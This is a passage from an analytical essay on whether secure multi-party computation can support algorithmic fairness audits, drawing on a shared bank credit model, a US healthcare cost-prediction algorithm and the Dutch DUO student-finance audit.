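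*Challenges in Algorithmic Fairness when using Multi-Party Computation Models* (Wibaut, Dunning and van Egmond, 2024) gives the example of three banks that use MPC to train a shared credit model. Suppose one bank finds that the model treats its female customers worse. The cause might be the bank's own data, the shared model or the choice of metric. To find out, the banks would have to disclose their goals, how they use the model and the make-up of their data, which conflicts with their reason for using MPC. The affected bank may also be unable to change the model, and a change that helps its customers could harm another bank's customers.

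The banks may disagree on what to measure. One might refuse loans to customers whom the model rates as high risk, so it should compare how often it wrongly refuses men and women. Another might offer extra credit to low-risk customers, so it should compare how often reliable men and women receive the offer. Each bank's decisions also affect the data for the next version of the model, so a bias that starts at one bank can spread to the others.

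The objection is weaker for an audit of one employer in which only group membership is secret. The employer can still read every file and inspect its own software, and the parties can test a suspected cause inside the protocol. In the running example, they could count selections by district. They would find that both groups are selected at the same rate within each district, so district accounts for the gap.

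An MPC audit can test a possible cause of a disparity only if someone already suspects it. Suppose the software marks people down for a two-year gap in employment, which is more common among women in this applicant pool. If nobody thinks to count by employment gaps, every audit will show the disparity but not its cause. Testing each possible cause also divides the applicants into smaller groups and uses up the privacy budget. An investigator who can read the records doesn't have to guess the cause in advance, and MPC can't fully replace that access.

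### An exact audit of a bad objective

A correct audit can also make a system look legitimate when it should not exist in its current form. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives the example of software that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care. The software predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%.

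The software could have passed an audit that tested only whether it predicted costs equally well for both groups. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for the risk that an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, turns it into a technical target and presents it to the public with an auditor's approval. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors and who can contest a decision.

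MPC could make the laundering more effective, because the cryptography is impressive but does not affect the objective. Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos (2024), in *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, warn that these technologies can act as a veneer for unfair algorithms and make bias harder to discover. Their clearest example of how bias becomes harder to discover is anonymisation that removes protected attributes. An MPC audit avoids that problem by keeping the attributes available for calculation, but the warning about a veneer still applies fully. *The ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) adds that businesses can use these tools to profit from data while pointing to their compliance efforts.

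Defenders reply that critics are judging MPC as if it were the whole system rather than one component. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) argues that the conflict between using data and preventing its misuse is less fundamental than it looks. It divides the problem into five parts: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and governance of how information flows. MPC mainly supplies input privacy. Differential privacy can help with output privacy, signed inputs with input verification, and public proofs with output verification.

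This addresses complaints about leaks and false results well, but it only partly addresses bias laundering. A protocol can enforce a rule about which calculations the parties may run, but it can't ensure that the rule is sensible or that patients had any say in whether the software should predict cost or need.

### An auditor with legal access

Secure multi-party computation may be unnecessary if the law lets a trustworthy body see the data. An audit of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, is a useful test of this. Students who live away from their parents receive about €200 a month more than those who live at home, and DUO used an algorithm to look for false claims. It scored students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Investigators then decided whom to check, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

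Because of the GDPR, DUO did not record students' origins. According to *DUO CUB*, a repository of the audit's data, DUO sent Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, information on eight populations of students. The office returned only totals by country of birth and origin, covering more than 300,000 students from 2014 to 2022. The outside auditor, Algorithm Audit, combined these totals with DUO's unpublished data from the algorithm, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

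Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports figures showing that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others, even when the risk of fraud was low. If the risk score had been the only problem, inspectors should have visited students with equally low scores at similar rates, so the investigators' own selection probably contributed.

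The auditor used totals for separate groups of students and access to DUO's process to narrow the search for causes, without seeing any individual student's origin. This weakens the claim that hiding the attribute prevents anyone from finding causes. It also weakens the case for MPC, because a private set intersection could have produced the same totals, but its main benefit would have been to hide DUO's lists from a statistics office that already held the students' origins.

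The exact figures also came late in the affair. Students' appeals first raised suspicions of bias, and journalists investigated. The education minister stopped the algorithm and commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate, and it found indirect discrimination. When the cabinet apologised in spring 2024, the evidence on students' backgrounds still consisted of surnames and assessments. The statistics office's figures then showed that the disparity was worse than people had thought. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

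Few other audits would be as easy as the one of DUO, because Statistics Netherlands already had the relevant attribute and DUO was a public agency under political pressure to open its records. Few registers record religion or sexual orientation, and a private employer may have no statistics office willing to help. In those cases someone has to collect the answers from applicants, and MPC offers them much more protection than it would have offered DUO's students. MPC could not have made the DUO audit happen earlier, because Statistics Netherlands could have matched the records in any year after 2014, with or without cryptography, if someone had asked.
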